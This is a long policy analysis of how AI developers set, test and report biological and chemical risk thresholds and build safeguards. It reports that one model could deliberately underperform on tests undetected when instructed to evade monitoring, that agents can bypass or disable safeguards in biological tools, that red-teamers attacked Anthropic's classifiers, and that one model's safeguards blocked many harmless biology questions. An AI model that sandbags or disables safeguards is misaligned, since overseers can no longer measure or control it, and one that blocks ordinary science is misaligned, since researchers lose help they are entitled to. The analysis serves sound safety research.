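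Anthropic has also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", since the overall danger depends on every developer. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but dropping the pledge removes the strongest response in a close race, when competitive pressure is highest.

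OpenAI had already reserved similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

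When uncertain, OpenAI has acted early at the lower level, High. It treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Its general rule is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, although the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how its refusals are scored, as it did for GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra for approved life science organisations. OpenAI's test of biological risk knowledge has an indicative threshold of 80% for High. The model scored 78.3% without credit for refusals. In case safety training was hiding knowledge, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct, which was 85.0%, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported. The adjustment makes sense because the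 threshold concerns what the model knows, not what it is willing to answer. After adjustment, the model exceeded the High threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI kept it at High, one level below Critical.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would change its Preparedness Framework. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and Astra appeared close to the Critical threshold for cyber-attacks. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Most of that framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

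By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, from research to internal use and then to external release. These are significant changes in procedure, but they do not redefine High or Critical for biology. The April 2025 thresholds therefore seem to remain in force, and OpenAI still used them for GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

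The company also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and divided responsibility for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among other units, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. This could bring the work closer to the people who build the models, but make it harder to know who is responsible for saying that a model has crossed a threshold.

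In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. A precise threshold has limited value if the company can respond to it with safeguards of unknown effectiveness.

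### Turning a threshold into a number

Anterola and colleagues try to make company thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success, measured in casualties for biology. The risk that AI adds is the total across types of attack with AI minus the total without it.

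An attacker usually has to get through several stages, so P is itself a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each p is the probability of completing one stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. This condition matters because skills carry over, so someone who completes one difficult laboratory stage is more likely than average to complete the next. For the same reason, the probabilities are estimated separately for each type of attacker.

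Take an invented attack with four unnamed stages. Without a model, an attacker completes them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1:

P = 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.004

With ten attempts a year and 100 deaths per success, the expected harm is 10 × 0.004 × 100 = 4 deaths a year. If a model raises the first probability from 0.4 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, P doubles to 0.008 and the expected harm rises to 8 deaths a year. If the model also raises the third probability from 0.5 to 0.75, P reaches 0.012, three times the original, because the two improvements multiply (2 × 1.5 = 3). A model can therefore greatly increase the total risk without helping at every stage.

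A very difficult stage still limits the overall probability of success. Suppose the last stage's probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1. Even if the model makes the other three stages certain, P cannot exceed 0.001. Without the model, P would have been 0.00004, so the model has made success 25 times as likely. This would count as a major warning under a threshold based on the multiple, but might not under one based on the absolute probability.

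Sometimes an attacker can complete a stage in more than one way. The authors combine these alternative routes with a different formula:

p = 1 − ∏(1 − p of each route)

The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. The formula is one minus the chance that every route fails. If the last stage in the original example has two independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1, then p = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. P for the whole attack rises from 0.004 to 0.0076, even though neither route has become easier. An estimate that considers only one route can make a bottleneck look much safer than it is.

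The method also accounts for who can use the model by multiplying AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights. In the first version of the example, the model added 4 expected deaths a year. If vetting users reduced exposure to a tenth of the public level, that would fall to 0.4. Only measurement can show whether a real vetting scheme achieves such a reduction.

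### Why biology has no numerical floor

For cyber-attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum trigger that a model crosses if it can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at least once within a set computing budget. Outsiders can run this test. The paper's estimates of the resulting financial damage are much less reliable, but the trigger does not depend on them.

They could not produce an equivalent for biology. A model of cyber risk can be checked against records of many attacks, but there are hardly any records of sophisticated biological attacks. N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for the whole chain, and H is hypothetical. Experts can estimate how likely an imaginary novice is to complete a stage, and careful methods can improve those estimates, but there is no record of outcomes to correct them against.

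Testing doesn't fill the gap. The paper examined seven candidate measures, and none met all three of its conditions: validation by the wider field, coverage of the whole chain, and scores low enough that the test still distinguishes between models. A virology test has outside validation and still distinguishes between models, but it covers only one stage. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole chain, but other groups cannot repeat them.

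Most existing tests also measure the stages where information is the main obstacle, and models are already very good at some of these. The stages that depend on materials, equipment and practical skill may limit P much more, but there is little evidence about them. They may not stay difficult, because biological design tools and laboratory automation could turn some physical or practical problems into ones that software can help with. Any reassurance from this bottleneck therefore needs regular checking.

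They do describe what a biological floor might look like. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer would run many simulations across those ranges. The floor would apply if the overall probability of success rose by more than an agreed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The increase would also have to come from the bottleneck stages, because otherwise high scores on tests of information could trigger the floor even if the real risk had barely changed.

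The missing inputs are the experts' stage-by-stage estimates. Even with them, two assumptions would remain in dispute: how strongly success at one stage predicts success at the next, and how many alternative routes attackers have. The floor is also meant for mass-casualty weapons, so it would apply only to attacks far larger than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

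### A common floor or company discretion

The best argument for a common floor comes from cyber-attack capabilities, which two companies handled differently in the same month. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber-attacks and added safeguards, after the model completed the 32-step simulation in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues would have had both companies respond. If one developer can keep a weaker trigger, or none, others face pressure to weaken theirs. Google DeepMind similarly writes in its framework that risk mitigation works for society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection.

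Regulators have a practical reason to want more uniformity. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that biological evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Providers also keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report these risks. If two companies report that their models are "below the threshold", a regulator may be unable to tell whether the models are equally safe.

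The case for discretion is that a numerical threshold chosen now would probably be wrong. If regulators tied it to a saturated test, almost every new model would trigger it, and companies would spend effort safeguarding models that pose little extra danger. If they tied it to the full chain, they would have no accepted way to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that companies should decide using several kinds of evidence, and that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Discretion also allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen safeguards before they had proof that a model had crossed the lower threshold, whereas a strict numerical rule might have let them wait.

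Two proposals from November 2026 try to get past this disagreement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies set hazard levels for AI and specify the safeguards for each within six months. The scheme follows the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months is very little time to produce the missing evidence for biology. A laboratory's biosafety level also depends on known organisms and procedures, whereas a developer may not know everything its model can do.

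OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on general capability instead. Developers would compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to pass a certain level until they could monitor AI behaviour better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he acknowledged that developers use different test data and that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks. Perplexity also does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A shared limit might slow the race among developers, but it would be a crude trigger for biological safeguards because two models with equal scores could differ greatly in their knowledge of pathogens.

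On present evidence, companies have a good case for keeping discretion over the exact threshold number, but a much weaker one for using different definitions and keeping their reasoning private. They could agree now on what kind of novice they mean and which baseline year they use. They could also publish their estimates for each stage, with the uncertainty, and explain any departure from a threshold's literal wording. They could do all of this without a fixed numerical threshold for biology, and it would supply much of the evidence needed to defend one.

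## Testing a model and reporting the result

Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold. NIST's AI 800-1 describes four types of test in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse: automated benchmarks, assistant tasks, expert assessments and uplift studies. Benchmarks are the cheapest but show the least about what a person could do with the model, while uplift studies show the most and are the most expensive.

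Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so most tests use a substitute. NIST sorts these substitutes by how closely they resemble misuse. A close substitute is a safe proxy, such as making a harmless virus that requires the same techniques as a dangerous one. More remote substitutes include a single step of the harmful process, a task that needs similar skills, and an easier task. An easier task is informative mainly when a model fails it, and by January 2025 the best models often matched human experts on such tasks.

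### Question benchmarks

An automated benchmark is a set of questions, usually hundreds or thousands, with a standard way of marking the answers. A developer can run it on every version of a model and compare the results. The questions may be multiple-choice, which lets a model eliminate implausible options without knowing the answer, or open-ended, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. If the questions are on the internet, the answers may be in the model's training data.

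OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June for an earlier version of the company's life science model, reports six tests of hazardous capability.

| Test | What the model had to do | Score | Threshold given in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correct an error in a published laboratory protocol (108 questions) | 36.4% | None |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct an error in an unpublished protocol that a scientist had used (156 questions) | 53.3% | None |
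| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone without hands-on experience | 81.1% | None |
| Virology troubleshooting | Select every likely cause or remedy for a failed experiment | 51.2% | None |
| Protein binding | Pick out the one protein in five that binds to its target | 3.1% | 50% |
| DNA design | Produce better designs than a free program | 13.6% | 80% |

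OpenAI designed these tests carefully. It rewrote the ProtocolQA questions, originally multiple-choice, to make them harder. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures from their own laboratories and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. But the same model's scores range from 3% to 81% across the tests, so a score means little unless the reader knows how hard the test is.

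Comparing a model's score with that of human experts makes the result easier to interpret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. This is strong evidence that the model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, because the experts can carry out experiments despite their lower score, and the model's user may not be able to.

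Benchmark scores also measure a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers gave it adversarial instructions to evade monitoring. This does not show that a model would do so unprompted, but it means that a low score no longer proves a lack of ability.

### Assistant tasks and expert assessments

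In an assistant task, the tester asks the model for a piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, and experts use a rubric to mark whether it is accurate, complete and realistic to follow. This is closer to actual use than a quiz is, but a protocol can look right to an expert and still fail in the laboratory. NIST therefore recommends checking whether the experts' marks predict success in uplift studies.

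In newer assistant tasks, the model carries out a whole project. The company Sequitur Research built a simulated laboratory for OpenAI in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model received no guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most attackers would not have. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's concession that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result, so it is unclear what OpenAI would do about a high score.

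In an expert assessment, specialists either judge the model's answers or question it freely, much as a malicious user might. Free questioning can uncover dangers that no benchmark author thought of. The results depend heavily on who asks the questions and how long they spend, so NIST suggests structured forms and fixed criteria to reduce variation.

OpenAI ran an open-ended test with two leading experts in pandemic science. The experts used a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive information about biological threats with short, general prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might do at an early stage. According to the passage Turner quotes, they concluded that the model was weak at inventing threats and struggled to combine known ideas creatively. OpenAI understandably kept the details secret. The finding is reassuring about novices looking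 for ideas, but it does not cover a trained biologist who already has an idea and asks detailed questions.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. NIST distinguishes three kinds: studies of single computer-based or web-based tasks, studies in which people plan the whole path from idea to release without physical work, and laboratory studies. NIST considers uplift studies more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people accomplish.

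Good uplift studies are hard to run. Participants should be as skilled as the attackers the developer is worried about, and NIST recommends testing their skill instead of asking them to rate themselves. They need time to learn to use the model, and in a laboratory they need several attempts, because people improve a lot after their first failures. The researchers must also keep the groups from sharing information. NIST advises looking at the best performers as well as the average, since a few highly successful people could pose a serious risk even if most gain little.

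In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

At first sight, the models didn't help. But the percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the entire difference is about one person. The ratio of the two success rates is:

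0.052 / 0.066 ≈ 0.79

A standard 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed than the whole series. This analysis suggested that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect (1) and a doubling (2). The researchers did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned as the main result.

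Settling the question would take a much larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a study needs roughly 320 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and every participant would need laboratory space and supervision. Their trial also used models from mid-2025, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about models released in late 2026.

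By contrast, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not use them as well as they could have. Uplift could therefore rise as people become more skilled at using models, even if the models stay the same.

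The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured tasks in which information is the main obstacle, while the novices in Hong's trial also had to handle cells and equipment. Together, the studies suggest that developers shouldn't infer laboratory success from benchmark scores or treat Hong's laboratory result as evidence that models are harmless. When results conflict, NIST recommends erring on the side of caution. OpenAI did this in 2025 with both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

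### A proposed test for material uplift

Even a well-run study doesn't settle how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for judging this that researchers should set before they begin. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tried the method on a model before its release.

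The criteria cover three matters:

- **Participants.** They must have a little relevant education, but not much. For chemistry and biology, this means at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field. The nuclear study had no minimum and a maximum of two courses.
- **Scope of the attack.** The scenario must involve a CBRN weapon and at least 100 casualties, and the plan must cover several stages, such as acquiring resources, production and delivery.
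- **The model's contribution.** Uplift must be "material", which means statistically significant and large enough to matter, compared with public tools such as a search engine. Additional criteria ask whether the model's instructions are as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and whether it helps users succeed reliably.

Participants write attack plans, and specialists who don't know which group wrote which plan score them. Gupta and colleagues divide the participants into three groups. Group A plans without the model on the first day and revises with it on the second. Group B plans without the model, and Group C plans with it from the start, each for one day only. The design gives two measures:

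generative uplift = (average score of Group C) − (average first-day score of Groups A and B)

revisionist uplift = (Group A's second-day score) − (Group A's first-day score)

The separation is useful because someone who already has a rough plan may need different help from someone starting with nothing. The study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, but in all four CBRN domains, some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for their instructions. Expert-level instructions don't necessarily produce uplift, because people with a search engine may find equally good instructions.

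The measure of revisionist uplift lacks a control group that revises its plans on the second day without the model. Suppose Group A's average score rises from 5.0 to 6.5. If another day with a search engine would have raised it to 6.0, the model contributed only 0.5 points, but the formula attributes all 1.5 to the model. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would solve this.

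The method also relies on specialists to estimate a plan's chance of success, and again there are hardly any real attacks to check their estimates against. The laboratory trial gives a reason to doubt these estimates, since good information did not clearly lead to practical success there. The estimates are more useful for comparing two groups of plans than for predicting what would happen if someone carried them out.

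Some positive results could also arise by chance. Four domains, two kinds of uplift and the paper's nine scoring measures make 72 possible comparisons. If researchers treated these as independent tests at the usual 5% level, they would expect three or four positive results even from a useless model. The radiological finding therefore depends on how strictly the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. A study that is too small will often make the opposite error and miss significant uplift in chemistry or biology when it exists. An earlier RAND planning study, which Gupta and colleagues describe, had only 15 teams and found no significant difference with 2023 models.

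The framework also requires success "with a given frequency" but lets whoever runs the study set that frequency. It excludes attacks with fewer than 100 casualties, and it excludes trained scientists, whom NIST treats as a separate type of attacker. Participants received an agent and a target, so the study did not measure whether the model would help them choose either. Still, fixing the participants, baseline and decision rule in advance would make it harder for a company to reinterpret an inconvenient result. Other developers could do the same without accepting all of Amazon's choices.

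### Scoring the questions a model refuses

Safety training can make a model's test score understate its capability, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6's score on the biorisk knowledge test rose from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the 80% threshold for High.

Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in which questions it will answer and who can use it. Astra refused 29.2% of this test's questions and scored 63.3% without credit for refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The two models presumably contain the same biology knowledge, so the 15-point difference in their unadjusted scores comes mostly from their different refusal rates.

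OpenAI's adjustment gives a cautious upper estimate, because the model would probably get some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. If C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and R the number of refusals, the three possible scores are:

unadjusted = C / (C + W + R)

refusals as correct = (C + R) / (C + W + R)

refusals excluded = C / (C + W)

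Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its unadjusted score is 60%. It scores 75% if the tester excludes refusals and 80% if the tester counts them as correct, as OpenAI does. If the threshold for concern is 80%, the model reaches it only under OpenAI's method.

These formulas treat each question as having one answer, but for the biorisk test OpenAI takes the model's most common answer from 32 attempts. This may explain why the adjustment added only 6.7 points for GPT-Rosalind-6 even though the model refused 9.4% of the questions. The model may have refused some questions on a few attempts and still given the right answer most often.

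Excluding refusals assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, which is less reliable when a model refuses many of them. In an earlier test, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of some biology question sets, yet did better than a newer model on the remaining questions. Those two models may have known more or refused the harder questions.

OpenAI's method is safer for deciding whether to add safeguards because it errs towards overestimating what the model can do. It can be misleading when used to compare models, since a model could score higher by refusing more. Reports should give the unadjusted score and the refusal rate beside any adjusted score, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changes the result.

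A better solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio received what it calls a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards in the model or the system around it. Such a variant largely removes the need to guess about refused questions, but only the developer can supply one, and it has to be kept secure.

### Agents with biological tools

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps, often by operating other software. An agent with access to biological design tools may be able to do things that neither the agent nor the tools could do alone.

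OpenAI's DNA design test shows why testing a model and a design program separately can mislead. OpenAI asked GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to design sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and compared them with the output of Ledidi, a free design program. The model's designs beat Ledidi's only 13.6% of the time, but an agent doesn't have to beat Ledidi if it can run it for its user. A novice who could not install the software, prepare the input or understand the output might then get results as good as the software can produce. Testing Ledidi alone would not reveal this danger either, because it cannot plan a project or explain its results to a novice.

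The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from July, describes two ways that combining AI agents with biological tools could increase risk. Agents could help non-experts choose and operate tools that normally require training in both biology and computing. They could also help experts design something more dangerous than those experts could before. According to the brief, a RAND study has already found that agents can carry out the first steps of selecting and operating several biological tools.

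Some developers of biological tools restrict access or remove hazardous data before training, but the Forum warns that an AI agent might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers or help a user restore the missing data. It also cites experiments in which RAND researchers found that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents can bypass or disable them.

Outside testers have begun to measure how well AI agents can rebuild tools. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent has to reproduce a published biological AI model from scientific papers. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes outperforming the published results. A developer who tested the agent only with the tools it had at launch would miss the tools it could build later.

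Access to tools can also change ordinary test results. NIST notes that in pilot studies by the US and British AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and bioinformatics software. In a smaller example, Infobae reports that SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra on a test of specialised biology fell from 61.6% to 59.2% after a correction, because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not.

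Tools don't necessarily make a model good at design. In OpenAI's protein binding test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had a computer, a browser and predicted three-dimensional structures, but solved only 3.1% of the problems within four attempts. This is useful evidence about one task with one set of tools. It goes out of date when the model or the tools improve, so developers need to repeat such tests after major changes to either.

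NIST's appendix suggests giving a general-purpose model access to such tools during testing, but gives no procedure for choosing which combinations to test. The Forum's brief also calls for better evaluation methods without specifying any. A practical starting point would be to test each new model with the most capable freely available tools, since anyone can obtain them.

### The missing chemistry tests

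OpenAI gives its models a single rating for "Biological and Chemical" capability, but almost all the evidence it publishes for that rating is about biology. All six hazard tests in the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are biological. Judging by their titles, none of the eight tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is about chemistry. SecureBio's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are also about biology, so they don't fill the gap.

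OpenAI does test chemistry, but it presents the results as evidence of a benefit. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 includes a medicinal chemistry test, on which the model scored 27.5%. The test covers predicting toxicity and planning how to make a molecule, which are both dual-use skills. Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on medicinal chemistry, compared with 28.9% for its predecessor in the same comparison. OpenAI reports the improvement as useful for drug discovery and sets no threshold at which it would become a concern.

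Companies may run chemical weapons tests on their models without publishing them. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, but a report could still state that a chemical test took place, how many questions it had and whether the model exceeded the threshold. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a High rating in this combined domain reflects any measured ability in chemistry.

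The public alternatives are limited. DualChem covers dual-use chemistry, and the Amazon study covers chemical attack planning along with the other CBRN domains. Neither measures whether a novice with a model could complete harmless laboratory work that resembles the production of a chemical weapon. A chemical counterpart to Hong and colleagues' trial would be valuable, although it would need strict controls on which substances and reactions participants used.

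### STREAM and the contents of a report

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025. Its criteria concern what a model report should disclose:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and marked it
- how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability
- how the model performed
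- how people performed on the same test
- what the developer concluded and why.

Gupta and colleagues found that no model report satisfied the criteria. This finding concerns disclosure, so it doesn't show that the tests were bad. A company could also meet every criterion by fully reporting a weak test. The first version of STREAM focuses on benchmarks, which leaves human studies to proposals such as Amazon's.

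The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 explains clearly what each of its six tests measures, but it gives no human baselines or margins of error, and it omits the number of questions in the biorisk and virology tests. OpenAI writes that the model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting, yet the model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The ProtocolQA difference was 0.9 percentage points, or about one question in 108. With so few questions, sampling error alone is about nine points in either direction, so OpenAI may be right to treat the scores as equal, but readers would have needed a reported margin of error to check.

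The same applies to the 80% threshold for biorisk knowledge. If that test had 100 questions, a score of 78.3% would have a margin of error of about eight points, so an evaluator could not say with confidence that the model was below the threshold, even before considering refusals.

Some information needs to stay private. NIST advises caution about publishing detailed threat scenarios, new routes to a weapon or information about particular pathogens, and suggests sharing such material with a limited group instead. Sample sizes, participants' backgrounds, the number of runs and the tools available to the model are much less sensitive, and NIST encourages developers to disclose them. Most of what STREAM asks for is this less sensitive kind of information.

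A report can also go out of date without a new model being released. SecureBio regularly repeats BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that tests whether models refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A launch-day report would then have been wrong about how the model treated ordinary biology questions.

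## Blocking hazardous outputs without blocking ordinary science

If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer needs safeguards that block dangerous answers but still allow the rest of chemistry and biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the options for biology. Some limit a model's knowledge, some shape its responses, some detect misuse, and some control who can use the model or what it can connect to. A last group helps outsiders, such as companies that sell DNA, defend themselves.

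The Forum also noted how widely its members had adopted each safeguard. Only two safeguards, training the model to refuse and automatically monitoring requests and answers, appeared in every member's safety framework.

### What each layer does

The earliest layer of protection is filtering the training data. Before training begins, the developer uses keyword filters or a classifier to remove material such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, so that the model never learns them and can't reveal them. But knowledge of pathogens also supports vaccine research, so filtering may make the model worse at useful biology. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can also infer dangerous information from data that looked harmless. If the developer filtered too much or too little, it may have to train the model again, which is expensive. Developers can instead try to remove knowledge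 after training, which is called unlearning, but people may be able to reverse it with modest effort.

Trained refusal teaches a model to decline hazardous requests but does not remove its hazardous knowledge. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline and harmless requests to answer, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it relies on the model to classify requests correctly, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals.

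Classifiers check requests, answers or both while people use the model. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, which makes this the easiest layer to correct. But classifiers use computing power, add some delay and produce false positives. They can also misapply their rules or miss hazards that their training examples didn't cover.

Limits on tools restrict what a chatbot can do with other software. A developer might, for example, block requests to automate dangerous designs with a biological design tool. The Forum listed this as experimental in July 2025 and noted that these tools have so many legitimate uses that it is hard to define which uses to permit.

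Two other experimental ideas on the Forum's list look bad for any model that chemists or biologists rely on. One is to train the model on plausible but false information about dangerous procedures. The other is to slow down or degrade answers to suspicious users without telling them. A scientist wrongly flagged as suspicious could act on a false answer and have an accident, and wouldn't know there was a decision to appeal.

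Developers combine layers hoping they will fail on different requests. Suppose trained refusal misses 20% of hazardous requests and a classifier misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, both layers miss 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. If the classifier fails mainly on requests that also get past the refusal training, both could miss as much as 5%. But two layers that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests could together block nearly 1%.

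Determined users have defeated safeguards of all these kinds, so a developer needs to know how often each layer fails.

### Anthropic's figures for its classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what is allowed. A rule might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. Anthropic measured all the figures in this table itself.

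| | First system (2025) | Second system (2026) | Fable 5 biology update (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts | No figure in the announcement |
| False positives | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of queries refused | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted than before |
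| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% | No figure in the announcement |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the second system uses less computation because it works in two stages. First, a simple detector, or probe, checks every exchange using calculations the main model is already doing, which adds very little computation. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University article *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. A larger classifier then reads the flagged request and answer together, and the system combines its judgement with the probe's. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

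The two systems' protection figures are not comparable. The first system's 4.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded in an automated test, where the classifiers stopped about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked. For the second system, people spent more than 1,700 hours looking for weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That is a good result, but a real attacker might need only one of the eight answers.

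Both false-positive figures are somewhat uncertain. For the first system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. For the second system, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham et al. describe it as refusals in production traffic, which may include a few requests that the system was right to refuse.

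Both rates also cover traffic on every subject, and most of it isn't about biology or chemistry. Scientists need to know the rate for those two subjects, which could be much higher. If they made up 2% of conversations and accounted for all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 2.5% in those conversations.

### When the blocking is deliberate

Anthropic later launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable model usually answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company expected many false positives but accepted them because it thought Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with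 no interest in biology.

In an unreviewed outside test, an anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%). They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, so the blocking did not match the hazard very closely. No questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics were affected. The sample is small and heavy on biology, so 36% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would be blocked, and the test probably predates Anthropic's August update.

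For the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The 85% reduction in fallbacks should let people ask about laboratory results and symptoms again. But the announcement didn't say what share of harmless biology questions the classifier still blocked, or what share of hazardous ones it caught. Anthropic verified only that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A classifier can always reduce its false positives by blocking less, so a reduction means little without a detection rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, again gave only a relative figure, a 60% reduction in false positives for cybersecurity.

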